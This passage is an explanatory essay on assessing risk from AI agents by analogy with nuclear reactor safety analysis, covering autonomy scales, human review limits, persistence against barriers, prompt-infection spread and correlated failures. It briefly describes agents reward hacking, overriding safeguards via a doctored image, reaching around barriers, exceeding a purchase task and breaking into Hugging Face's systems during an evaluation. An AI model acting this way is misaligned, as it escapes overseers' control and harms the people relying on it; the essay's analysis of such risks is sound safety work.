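# How autonomy and network connections change the risk from AI agents

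## AI agents and physically bounded hazards

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Agents now write software, answer customers and make purchases, often with no person approving each step. Most of the methods governments use to judge dangerous technology originated with physically bounded hazards such as chemical plants, dams and reactors. These hazards are physically bounded because their location, the quantity of dangerous material they hold and the physics of how it spreads limit how far the harm can reach. Whether the same methods work for agents depends on how agents differ from these hazards.

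### From chatbot to agent

Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club with 200 members wants to remind everyone who has not paid this year's fee. A chatbot can write the reminder, but the treasurer still has to work out who owes money, find their addresses and send it.

An agent that gets the same request goes on from there to open the membership list and the bank's record of payments. It writes and runs a short program to compare the two, which produces a list of 43 names. It then logs in to the club's email account with a password the treasurer has stored for it and sends 43 messages. Before the login, a mistake has almost no effect. If the program fails to match "Liz Carter" with "Elizabeth Carter", the error is only in a list that nobody has seen. Once the emails go out, Ms Carter, who paid in January, has a demand for money in her inbox. The login and the emails are consequential actions,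 meaning they change something outside the agent's own workspace.

A chatbot and an agent may well run on the same model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed review of the science by independent experts, distinguishes the model (such as GPT-5) from the system around it (such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, web access and links to other applications). A system becomes an agent when developers add "scaffolding", meaning tools and the code that connects them to the model, so that it can plan, keep notes and act. Since developers can add scaffolding a piece at a time, the boundary between chatbot and agent is blurry. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues) grades systems instead of drawing a boundary, using how hard the goals are, how complicated the surroundings are, how well the system copes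 with surprises, and how far it can get without supervision.

How far an agent's actions reach depends on its credentials, the application programming interfaces (APIs) it can use, and whether it runs in a sandbox. A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to an account or system, and that system usually cannot distinguish the treasurer from an agent using the treasurer's password. An API is an agreed way for one program to send requests to another, and it lets the agent fetch the club's payments from the bank without a screen or a mouse. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside. If the agent compares its two lists inside a sandbox, a bad program can damage only copies. But an agent confined to the sandbox cannot send reminders, so it needs at least one credential that works outside to be useful to the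 treasurer.

Figures on what agents can do quickly go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams. "Reliably" and "often" are different standards, so the two reports can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but agents are clearly completing longer tasks than before.

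### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent chooses and carries out actions without a person approving them. Engineers have graded machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. It cites the levels of driving automation as an example of such a scale that became a basis for regulation.

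For AI agents, the same framework adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which differ in the role left to the user. At the tennis club, for example, the treasurer as operator would ask the agent to suggest a spreadsheet formula. As collaborator, the treasurer would split the work with the agent and could take over its share at any moment. As consultant, the treasurer would answer questions, such as whether students should get a gentler letter, while the agent planned and did the work. As approver, the treasurer would hear from the agent only in cases marked in advance as risky, such as sending mail to members. As observer, the treasurer could watch the agent work.

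Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the agent is and what it can act on. The model and tools can be identical at all five of their levels. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run unattended all year, with very high autonomy and nothing it could damage. It matters for accidents that the "user" in their scheme may be another AI agent, because an agent that asks permission at every step can then count as barely autonomous with no person involved. The definition above counts only approval by a person.

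In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) instead base their scale on what the program controls. At the lowest level, software only prints the model's output. At higher levels, the model chooses which tool to run, then whether to take another step, and at the highest level it writes and runs new code. They argue that risk to people rises as the user gives up more control. To support this, they sort published claims about agents' benefits and harms by the value involved. This makes a reasoned case about how the risks arise but doesn't include a count of accidents.

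The same agent can rank very differently on the two scales. The treasurer's agent writes and runs its own code, which puts it at the top of the table in Mitchell and colleagues, though in their text they reserve "fully autonomous" for code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". If it has to consult the treasurer before every action, it ranks near the bottom of the other scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the competing definitions, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The label is therefore rather uninformative, and it is more useful to ask which consequential actions an agent can take before a person checks them.

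### How engineers assess a reactor

The Virginia Electric Power Corporation runs the Surry Power Station, a nuclear plant in southeastern Virginia. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied the plant repeatedly, in a line of work that goes back to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

Analysts start with the quantity of dangerous material, here the radioactive contents of the core, and estimate what share could escape. A 1982 study for the NRC assumed severe core damage, the loss of every safety system, and failure of the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) after an hour and a half. It estimated that 45 percent of the core's iodine and 67 percent of its cesium would escape. The NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project* (2013) modelled specific accidents in detail and found much smaller releases. The worst Surry scenario released 16 percent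 of the iodine. The other scenarios, at Surry and a second plant, mostly released between 0.5 and 2 percent of the iodine and cesium.

Analysts trace the chains of failures that could lead to a release and estimate how often each would occur. The most likely severe accident at Surry is a long blackout in which the plant loses all its alternating current, estimated at about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or once in 50,000 years of running one reactor. A faster blackout, which also disables the steam-driven pumps, is estimated at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. The 16 percent release requires a pipe to burst outside the containment, estimated at 3 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year.

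A plume grows wider and taller with distance, so the material in it thins out. The analysts use local weather records to work out who breathes how much of it. They also model the evacuation, including the road network and the bridges that an earthquake might bring down. For the burst pipe, the NRC calculated a risk of early death of about 10⁻¹⁴ within a mile of the site boundary, and for every other scenario it calculated zero. The calculation for the 1982 case had given 45 early deaths.

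Emergency planning zones around nuclear reactors reflect this decline in danger with distance. *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (Collins, Grimes and Galpin, 1978) introduced them on behalf of a joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency. The task force chose a radius of about 10 miles for direct exposure to the plume and about 50 miles for contaminated food and water. According to the NRC, the task force reasoned that most core melts would not require protective action beyond 10 miles, that even the worst would generally not cause life-threatening doses beyond that distance, and that officials could expand a good plan for the inner zone if they turned out to be wrong. CustomsMobile's reprint of the federal rules, checked in August 2026, still lists 10 and 50 miles for large reactors, with adjustments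 for terrain, population and access roads.

What remains is to put frequency and harm together. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), which covered Surry and four other plants, defines overall risk as the product of the two. If accident sequence *i* happens *fᵢ* times a year and does harm *cᵢ*, then

risk = *f₁c₁* + *f₂c₂* + *f₃c₃* + …

If the long blackout at Surry happened and the plant's extra emergency equipment went unused, a person living within 10 miles would have about a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of a fatal cancer from the accident. Multiplying that chance by the blackout's frequency gives a risk on the order of one in a billion per reactor-year. The NRC's figure is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which differs because the inputs here are rounded. The agency advises caution with any result below 10⁻⁷, because events that nobody studied could easily add more risk than that.

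The product of frequency and harm can be the same for frequent small accidents and rare enormous ones, so analysts also draw a curve. The horizontal axis shows a level of harm *x*, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents at least that bad occur: the sum of *fᵢ* over every sequence with *cᵢ* ≥ *x*. The Surry figures give a crude version, with the share of iodine released as the measure of harm. The two blackouts, with releases of very roughly one percent, have a combined frequency of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Only the burst pipe releases as much as 16 percent, and it is about 700 times rarer. The curve falls steeply and ends, because no accident can release more than the core contains. In practice the curve is a band that covers a range of possible values. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of severe accident risks*, one of the technical studies behind the 1990 assessment, aimed to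 find that range for Surry and the reasons for it, and gave less weight to any single best estimate.

### Assumptions behind the method

The Surry nuclear plant has a known, fixed location, so planners can count the neighbours, estimate evacuation times and put up sirens years before anything goes wrong. An AI agent runs on a particular computer, but it can affect any system where its credentials work, including another company's servers on another continent. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is one case to check to see whether this happens in practice or whether agents mostly stay on the systems people assign to them.

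The method also requires analysts to define the largest credible accident. The core's inventory physically limits the harm, and analysts set a further limit by excluding very rare events. The 2013 study generally left out scenarios with a frequency below one in a million per reactor-year, or one in ten million where the containment fails early or the release bypasses it. Neither limit has an obvious counterpart for an agent, which has no physical inventory and no long operating record from which to estimate such low probabilities. But people can limit what an agent is able to do. An agent with access to one mailbox and a £50 spending limit cannot do much harm, and if it deletes a file that has a backup, someone can restore it. Evidence is therefore needed on whether such limits work in practice, and on how much of the damage people can undo when the limits fail.

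Cesium drifts with the wind and can't search for gaps in an evacuation plan, so engineers can treat a barrier's strength as a property of the barrier. An AI agent that meets a barrier may choose another route to its goal, so the chance that the barrier works depends partly on the agent. In one illustration from Feng and colleagues, a closely supervised agent reports a paywall to the user, who decides to skip the article. The illustration doesn't show how often less supervised agents would report the obstacle or find a way around it. An outsider may also hijack an agent by planting instructions. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem because terrorists choose their targets. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC required portable pumps and backup power that would help in a blackout, whatever its cause.

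Reactor accidents usually leave time to respond. Without intervention, the long blackout at Surry would begin to release radioactive material outside the plant after about 45 hours, the short blackout after 25, and the burst pipe after 13. The fastest scenario in the study, a blackout that ruptures a steam generator tube, takes about three and a half hours. Operators can use that time to fix the problem, and everyone else can use it to leave. By contrast, the tennis club's emails were gone in a minute. The risk depends on how the response time, from the start of the harmful process through detection and decision to stopping it, compares with the time it takes for the harm to occur. For agents, it would be useful to measure both times and find out whether automatic checks can intercept actions that happen too fast for a person to stop.

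Lastly, Surry has one operator and one national regulator, and nuclear liability treaties direct claims to the operator. Responsibility for an AI agent is split among more parties. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer of the model, the deployer who builds a product on it, the user who sets the task, the company that owns the computers, and any third party whose service the agent calls. In their hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld the credit card, and the airline could have insisted on a human buyer, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every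 uncompensated direct harm, but they leave open whether that party can be identified under existing law, especially across a border.

### Physical hazards that escape these limits

One objection is that some physical hazards also spread beyond the zones planned for them. After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet authorities evacuated about 135,000 people from places within 18 miles of the plant, according to the NRC's *Task CH4 Emergency Planning*. That distance is nearly twice the radius of the American planning zone for the plume, and the NRC had its staff re-examine the size of its zones. The fallout travelled much further, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away detected it before the Soviet government had announced the accident.

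The method works less well for epidemics. A pathogen has no fixed site, and it has no fixed inventory because it reproduces. If each case infects two others, a single case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection alone, so the initial amount of virus hardly matters. The pathogen crosses borders with its hosts, and no operator controls it.

The objection is right, and it also applies in reverse. An agent in a secure sandbox with no outside credentials is about as bounded as a hazard can be, and an agent that drives a car is itself a physical hazard. Reactors and agents therefore differ in degree, and the difference does not separate all physical hazards from all digital ones.

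Hazards differ in which of the five assumptions they break. Chernobyl broke the assumptions of a planning radius and a single responsible state, but the reactor could release only what was in it. An epidemic has no such limit, but the days between one round of infection and the next give health authorities time to act. An agent with broad credentials on many connected systems could in principle break all five assumptions at once. The tennis club's agent, with one mailbox and 200 addresses, breaks little besides the assumption about warning time.

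## How autonomy enters the risk calculation

Analysts multiplied the frequency of each possible accident at Surry by the harm it would do. An AI agent's autonomy can change both numbers, but "autonomy" covers several properties that enter the calculation at different points. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) identifies four characteristics that tend to give a system more agency, especially in combination: directness of impact, underspecification, goal-directedness and long-term planning.

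### Four characteristics of agency

Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no person in between. Of the four, it is the closest to the ordinary meaning of autonomy. If the tennis club's treasurer reads each reminder before it goes out, the treasurer has a chance to spot Ms Carter's name. Without that step, the agent makes just as many errors, but more of them cause harm.

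Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. An agent told to "send this letter to these 43 people" has nothing to decide, while one told to "get the fees in" has to decide almost everything. The looser instruction gives the agent more solutions to consider. Some may be better than anything the treasurer would have thought of. Chan and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with an apparently baffling move. Others may be things the treasurer would have forbidden if they had come to mind, such as publishing the names of the 43 on the club's website. Underspecification therefore raises the chance that an action is harmful. It probably also makes harmful actions harder to recognise, because a reviewer has no instructions to compare them with.

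A goal-directed system acts as if its designers had built it to achieve some quantifiable objective. If the treasurer's objective is the share of members who have paid, the agent can raise it to 100 percent by deleting the records of the 43 who haven't. Researchers call this reward hacking. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained to maximise its score left the course and went round in circles, scoring highly without finishing the race. More capable systems are not necessarily safer in this respect, since Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which reward hacking increased abruptly with larger models or longer training.

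Long-term planning mostly affects the size of the harm. When a system makes a series of decisions that depend on one another, each can look harmless, and the damage may appear only much later. Chan and colleagues mention evidence that one rent-setting algorithm contributed to higher rents across the United States, although no single decision seemed to matter much. The example is imperfect because repetition alone could have raised rents without any plan.

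An unattended agent whose only tool is a calculator can do little damage. The same is true of many factory robots, which run for long periods with no human operator but affect only the product in front of them. Chan and colleagues call such robots autonomous but say they lack agency. Their paper is from early 2023, when few people had used an AI agent, and it relies on argument and on examples from games and older algorithms. It gives reasons to expect each characteristic to raise the risk, but no way to tell by how much.

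### A model of interception

A simple model shows how much directness of impact can matter. Every number in it is illustrative. The expected number of harms per day that nobody stops is

unstopped harms = *N* × *p* × *m*

where *N* is the number of consequential actions the agent takes in a day, *p* is the chance that any one of them is harmful, and *m* is the chance that a harmful action escapes interception. Interception means stopping the action before it takes effect, whether a person or an automatic check does it.

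Suppose the probability *p* that an action is harmful is 0.1 percent, and that one reviewer can check 200 actions a day and catches 95 percent of the harmful ones. If the agent takes 200 actions a day, an average of 0.2 are harmful. The reviewer misses 5 percent of those, so 0.01 harmful actions a day get through, or one every 100 days.

Suppose the agent now takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful on average. The reviewer still checks 200 and still lets 0.01 harms through. Nobody checks the other 9,800 actions, which contain 9.8 harmful ones. The total is 9.81 unstopped harms a day, or about one every two and a half hours. The number of actions has risen 50-fold, but the number of unstopped harms has risen 981-fold because *m* has gone from 5 percent to 98.1 percent, even though the reviewer is just as careful.

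The reactor calculation similarly combines the frequency of accidents with the chance that the barriers fail. But the strength of the containment building at Surry doesn't depend on how many accidents happen that year. Human review can cover only a fixed number of actions a day, so it gives almost no protection when the agent takes far more than that. In this example, the reviewer prevents 0.19 harms a day whether the agent takes 200 actions or 10,000.

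Other arrangements do better:

| Arrangement at 10,000 actions a day | Unstopped harms a day |
|---|---|
| One reviewer checks 200 actions picked at random | 9.81 |
| One reviewer glances at all 10,000 and catches 5 percent of the harmful ones | 9.50 |
| Software picks out 200 actions that include 90 percent of the harmful ones, and one reviewer checks those | 1.45 |
| Fifty reviewers check everything | 0.50 |

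The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect hurried reviews to be common. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that where a person must approve every decision, either the person starts approving things without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. Sorting the actions by risk costs far less than hiring 49 more reviewers and achieves most of the same reduction, provided that the software can find 90 percent of the harmful actions.

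Checking actions afterwards does not change *m*. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often only detects or repairs them. Reviewing logs the next day cannot prevent the harms they record, but it can shorten the response time, which affects how large a harm becomes. Suppose the agent begins to make the same mistake in every action and someone stops it after an hour. About eight actions will have gone wrong by then if it takes 200 a day, and more than 400 if it takes 10,000.

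In practice, *p* is the hardest number to obtain. An agent with an average success rate of 99.9 percent might fail at random, or it might fail every time on one kind of case, which could do a lot of damage on a day when that case is common. A notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind. Autonomy can also lower *p* if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, as some driverless cars appear to.

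The model also counts all harms equally, even though ten wrong payments a day would ruin the tennis club and ten wrong reminders would only be a nuisance. To calculate the risk, an analyst still has to multiply the number of harms of each kind by their severity, as the NRC does.

### Hazards that make repeated attempts

So far we have assumed that each action has the same chance of causing harm, whatever happened before it. That is reasonable for a passive hazard, but an agent that fails to reach its goal may look for another way, so a small probability of harm per action can be misleading.

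The chance that a barrier will fail depends on how many times it is tested as well as how strong it is. If a harbour barrier holds 999 times out of 1,000 and faces one severe storm a year, its owner can expect about 1,000 years between failures. If an agent makes 5,000 independent attempts to get past a barrier with the same failure rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3 percent (1 − 0.999^5,000). Nothing limits the number of attempts the way the weather limits the number of storms.

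This also weakens the reviewer in the interception model. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 percent of harmful actions and judges each one independently. If an agent proposes the same harmful step in 20 different forms, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 percent.

The attempts may not be independent, however. The one-in-1,000 figure may describe an analyst's uncertainty about whether any way through exists. If one barrier in 1,000 has a flaw and the rest have none, an agent facing a sound barrier will fail whether it tries 5,000 times or five million, and the overall chance of success stays at 0.1 percent. Copies of the same model may also make similar attempts and all miss the same opening. And a defender who is paying attention can cut the agent off early, when the chance of a success is still low. It is only about 1 percent after ten independent attempts.

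An agent can also learn from its failures, so its attempts may not be independent and its overall chance of success may be higher. If exactly one of 1,000 possible routes works and the agent never tries a route twice, it will succeed by the thousandth attempt. If it instead chose a route at random each time, its chance of succeeding by then would be 63 percent. The same failure rate per attempt is therefore compatible with almost any overall result, so it is of little use to an analyst who doesn't know how many attempts to expect or how they depend on one another.

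There is some reason to expect agents to keep trying, because developers train them to persist through difficult tasks (Singh 2026, *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*). Users generally want this too. The treasurer has no use for an agent that gives up when the membership list fails to open. But we need experiments to learn how often an agent trained this way will persist against a barrier that somebody put there on purpose.

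### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy. They assess how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness. They see both benefits and risks for assistiveness and efficiency, and growing risks for privacy, safety and security.

Security is the clearest example of why Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at full autonomy. At the lower four levels of their scale, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block communication with third parties, for example. A fully autonomous agent can write and run new code, which can create breaches that its developers did not foresee. They add that steps that are safe individually may be harmful together, and they warn that an agent working through the same screens as its user can delete files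 or spend money without triggering any alarm. In the model above, these are all reasons to expect a higher *m*.

But a sandbox restricts code whether a person or an agent wrote it. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that an agent in a sandbox isn't fully autonomous by their definition, since its code stays within constraints that people set in advance. That reply makes their thesis easier to accept but also much narrower. The thesis would then allow the coding agents that many programmers already use, as long as their limits hold, and the disagreement would be about whether those limits hold.

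Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only because they compared several warning systems. This is a good argument for human approval where a mistake would be catastrophic and permanent. But those people had one alarm to judge and separate sources to check it against, advantages that a reviewer with 10,000 agent actions to check lacks.

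The claim that severity rises with autonomy is a judgement about designs, and nobody in this debate has measured it level by level. Mitchell and colleagues reasoned from published claims. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes five levels and assigns new dangers to each. It rates the lowest level as low-risk because scripted programs have little room to misbehave. Its example of the highest level is Samantha, the fictional AI companion in the film *Her*, for which there are no accident data. Such judgements may well be correct, just as engineers can conclude that a machine needs a guard before anyone is injured. But the ratings don't measure how much more dangerous one level is than the next.

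*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 publications and standards relevant to agents that help run computer networks and IT systems. It finds comparatively strong evidence about agents that only read data and help with diagnosis, but much less complete evidence about agents that change settings or that act and check the results in a continuous loop. The safety of these more autonomous agents is therefore unproven, but the review doesn't show that they do more harm.

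### Autonomy as a deployer's choice

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably become more capable indefinitely, but deny that it must therefore become more powerful. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. The organisations that deploy AI decide which accounts, tools and decisions to hand over to it, so loss of control should be prevented at the step from capability to power.

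For that step they recommend ordinary safety engineering, which includes giving a program only the access its task requires, making changes reversible, and installing circuit breakers that halt everything when some measure passes a threshold. They point out that reactors already need responses faster than a person can give, so engineers automate the fast parts with narrow tools and leave people in control of the whole system. Bilal and colleagues describe a version of this for agents. If a service slows down after an update, the agent may propose undoing the update. The change must pass automatic checks before it is applied to a small part of the system, and it is reversed if things get worse. The checks lower *m*, and the gradual start limits the damage when the checks fail.

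Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that risky uses will spread slowly. They had earlier listed about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as tools for assessing criminal risk, and most still used decades-old statistics. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways their tests don't reveal. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They also expect organisations to demand good performance in minor tasks before trusting a system with major ones. For example, an organisation would not give a more important job to a shopping robot that stole goods because it took "as quickly as possible" literally. In terms of the model, Narayanan and Kapoor expect *p* and *m* to fall before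 *N* rises where harm would be severe.

The reply *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is a normal technology, because its effects could be gradual at first even if it is not.

The two camps disagree less about responsibility than the titles suggest. Chan and colleagues insist that a system's agency does not reduce people's responsibility. Singh complains that talk of agents "going rogue" treats autonomy as the cause of an incident and hides the company's part in it. He calls an agent's freedom to choose its own course "delegated discretion", because someone has given it that freedom. An article on AIhub makes the same complaint but adds that autonomous systems act too fast for human oversight to intercept them. A deployer who gives an agent this discretion is therefore responsible for its actions but may have no chance to intervene while they happen,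 so precautions have to be in place beforehand. In practice, the camps differ on whether deployers can be relied on to take these precautions or whether some levels of autonomy should be off limits.

### Adoption in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor named the speed of adoption as a measure to watch, and wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, partly tested this in *How are AI agents used?* (2026) by classifying 177,436 publicly available tools for agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those 16 months, "action" tools, which let an agent change something rather than only read or analyse, grew quickly from 27 to 65 percent of use. But software and IT accounted for 90 percent of downloads, and most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as editing files.

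Stein estimated use from downloads, so these figures don't show whether anyone ran a tool afterwards. The stakes come from ratings of the occupation that a tool supports, so a file editor gets the same rating whether it edits a recipe or a hospital's network settings. The tools also don't show how autonomous an agent is, since some coding agents, as Stein notes, have a setting that skips requests for permission. Latent Space, a newsletter, reports that an Anthropic study found a person apparently involved in about 73 percent of its agents' tool calls.

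AI adoption in software development is no longer slow. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its own agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay cited an estimate that Americans spent 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours using generative AI in August 2024. The two usage figures cover different groups, since people who choose a coding agent are not typical workers.

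Payments fit the prediction less well. Early in 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies were holding back from agents that make purchases on their own, for fear that an agent might empty a bank account. A year later, Stein found that potentially high-stakes actions were growing fast in financial transactions. The evidence so far supports slow spread in most high-stakes work, with an exception in finance that may grow. The growth in finance supports Mitchell and colleagues' concern, but it doesn't show that the new uses have caused the harms they foresaw.

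Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that their prediction about precautions has done worse. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic measures to control their agents, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They maintain that known methods would have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July, during an evaluation. They also think the incident supports their view that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while agents are still far from causing serious harm. Both points can be true, but known methods lower the risk only if companies use them.

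The 2025 essay also predicted that the dangers of poorly supervised AI would naturally limit how much control people give up. Tredger (2026), in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, reports that the July intrusion did not reduce enthusiasm for agents. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because several of the professionals he quotes work for companies that sell security products, and people can be enthusiastic about agents while taking better precautions.

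Slow adoption also does not protect against people who intend harm. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point themselves in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026. They said that their argument about slow spread concerns jobs and the economy, and that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works.

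## How network connections affect the speed and size of harm

Even an agent working alone can do hundreds of wrong things before anyone stops it. Connections between systems can make the harm worse in three ways. A harmful process can copy itself from one system to the next, many systems can fail together because they share a model or a supplier, and systems that each work properly can still combine to produce a bad result.

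### The race between harm and response

When harm accumulates at a steady rate, the damage is proportional to the response time:

damage = *r* × *T*

Here *r* is the harm done per hour and *T* is the response time in hours. Halving the response time halves the damage.

A process that copies itself speeds up as it goes, because every system it reaches begins to affect others. If the number of affected systems doubles every *d* hours, the number after *T* hours is

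*A* = *A*₀ × 2^(*T*/*d*)

where *A*₀ is the number affected at the start. With one affected system and a doubling time of ten minutes, there are 64 after an hour, 4,096 after two hours and nearly 17 million after four. A defender who responds in two hours instead of four avoids more than 99.9 percent of the damage.

The formula also shows how long defenders have to respond. One affected system becomes about 1,000 after ten doublings. If each doubling takes a day, staff have ten days, enough to hold meetings and call in specialists. If each takes a minute, they have ten minutes and will probably still be checking whether the alarm is genuine. Chen and Heidemann wanted routers to react within seconds when they set out requirements for defences against worms such as Slammer, which are programs that copy themselves across a network.

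Making a network much larger does little to slow harm that doubles at each step. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment with up to a million agents in which a single doctored image carried instructions that overrode the agents' safeguards. The image spread through the agents' routine exchanges, and the number of steps it needed to reach them all grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of agents reached doubles at each step, the image reaches a thousand agents in about 10 steps and a million in about 20.

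The number of infected computers can't keep doubling forever. Heidemann (2006) describes an epidemic model, borrowed from medicine, in which each computer is susceptible, infected or removed. The spread slows as fewer susceptible computers remain.

It may also never get going. Suppose each affected system reaches *k* others before someone cleans it up, and each of those becomes affected with probability *q*. On average, each affected system then affects

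*R* = *k* × *q*

others. Starting from one system, the expected number of new cases in round *n* is *R*ⁿ. This grows from round to round if *R* is above 1 and dwindles to nothing if *R* is below 1. In the second case, the expected total, including the first system, is 1/(1 − *R*).

For example, suppose each agent that picks up malicious instructions passes them to 50 others, and 4 percent of those act on them. Then *R* is 2, and the number of new cases doubles every round. If every agent's owner allows it to contact only 20 others, *R* is 0.8 and the expected total is five cases, including the first, even if nobody ever responds. A fairly loose limit can therefore stop a process that would otherwise spread faster than people could respond. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi) uses this kind of model, called a branching process, to develop a strategy for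 automatically containing worms at an early stage.

Chance also affects whether an outbreak dies out. If each affected system affects a random number of others, following a Poisson distribution with an average of 2, about one in five outbreaks that start from a single system will die out without intervention. With an average of 1.1, more than four in five will. A company that has seen several malicious messages stop spreading therefore can't conclude that *R* is below 1.

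The same connections also carry alarms and repairs. A harmful process has to spread from one system to the next, but a supplier can send a repair to all its customers at once, and an email provider can revoke a stolen password with one command. These responses work only if someone detects the problem and the channels still function. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how local failures might grow into global ones, points out that a communications failure can hinder emergency coordination, which delays repairs and prolongs the failure. *T* then depends on the damage already done, and a calculation that treats *T* as fixed will be too optimistic.

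### What an agent needs to keep running

A worm can be a tiny program that runs on any computer with the flaw it exploits. A highly capable agent needs a large model, which runs on expensive hardware, usually in a data centre whose owner can shut it down. It also needs credentials, which their issuers can revoke, and for many purposes it needs money in an account that a bank can freeze. These requirements lower *R* for an agent that copies itself, because few of the computers it reaches can run it. They also give defenders several ways to stop it.

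Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching a system off is an effective safeguard in many settings. It works if people notice the danger in time, can reach the components responsible, and won't cause greater harm by stopping them.

Whether defenders can reach an agent's components depends on where its model runs. If every copy of the agent sends its requests to a commercial model through a stolen account, the provider can close the account. But some developers publish the numerical weights that define their models. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, and the developer can't recall the copies, so defenders have to find the hardware instead. The owner of the machines is likely to notice if a large model is taking them up. A small model is easier to hide but can usually do less.

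Most of these limits don't apply to malicious instructions, which can spread without the agent copying itself. Hammond and colleagues describe "prompt infection" attacks, in which each compromised agent forwards the instructions to other agents. Every victim already has a model, hardware and credentials, all paid for by its owner, so the number of potential victims grows as more people use agents. The provider of a popular model could still block the instructions for all its customers at once, but only after recognising them.

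Even when people can switch agents off, they may depend on them too much to do so. If a hospital's staff rota, drug orders and bed allocation all run through one set of agents, the managers may have the authority to switch them off but no way to run the wards the next morning. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest keeping independent fallback systems and people who know how to do the work, and testing the changeover in advance, all of which costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

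### Correlated failure

Harm can affect many systems at once without spreading between them. In a correlated failure, systems fail together because they share a model, a supplier or an input.

Suppose 10,000 companies each deploy an agent, and each deployment has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected number of losses is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 a year, so the expected cost is $100 million a year. The expected cost is the same whether the failures are independent or correlated.

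If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Most years have between 80 and 120 losses, and the chance of more than 150 is about one in a million. If the failures are perfectly correlated, perhaps because one flaw in a shared model affects every agent, each year has a 99 percent chance of no losses and a 1 percent chance of all 10,000 together, at a cost of $10 billion.

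Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. If there are *n* deployments, each with a probability *p* of a loss, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, then

variance = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

Across 10,000 deployments, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 to 100. Nobody would notice such a weak link by comparing two companies, but its effect adds up across about 50 million pairs of deployments.

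Spreading the companies over several models reduces the worst loss. The middle row of this table assumes that all users of a model fail together and that the four models fail independently.

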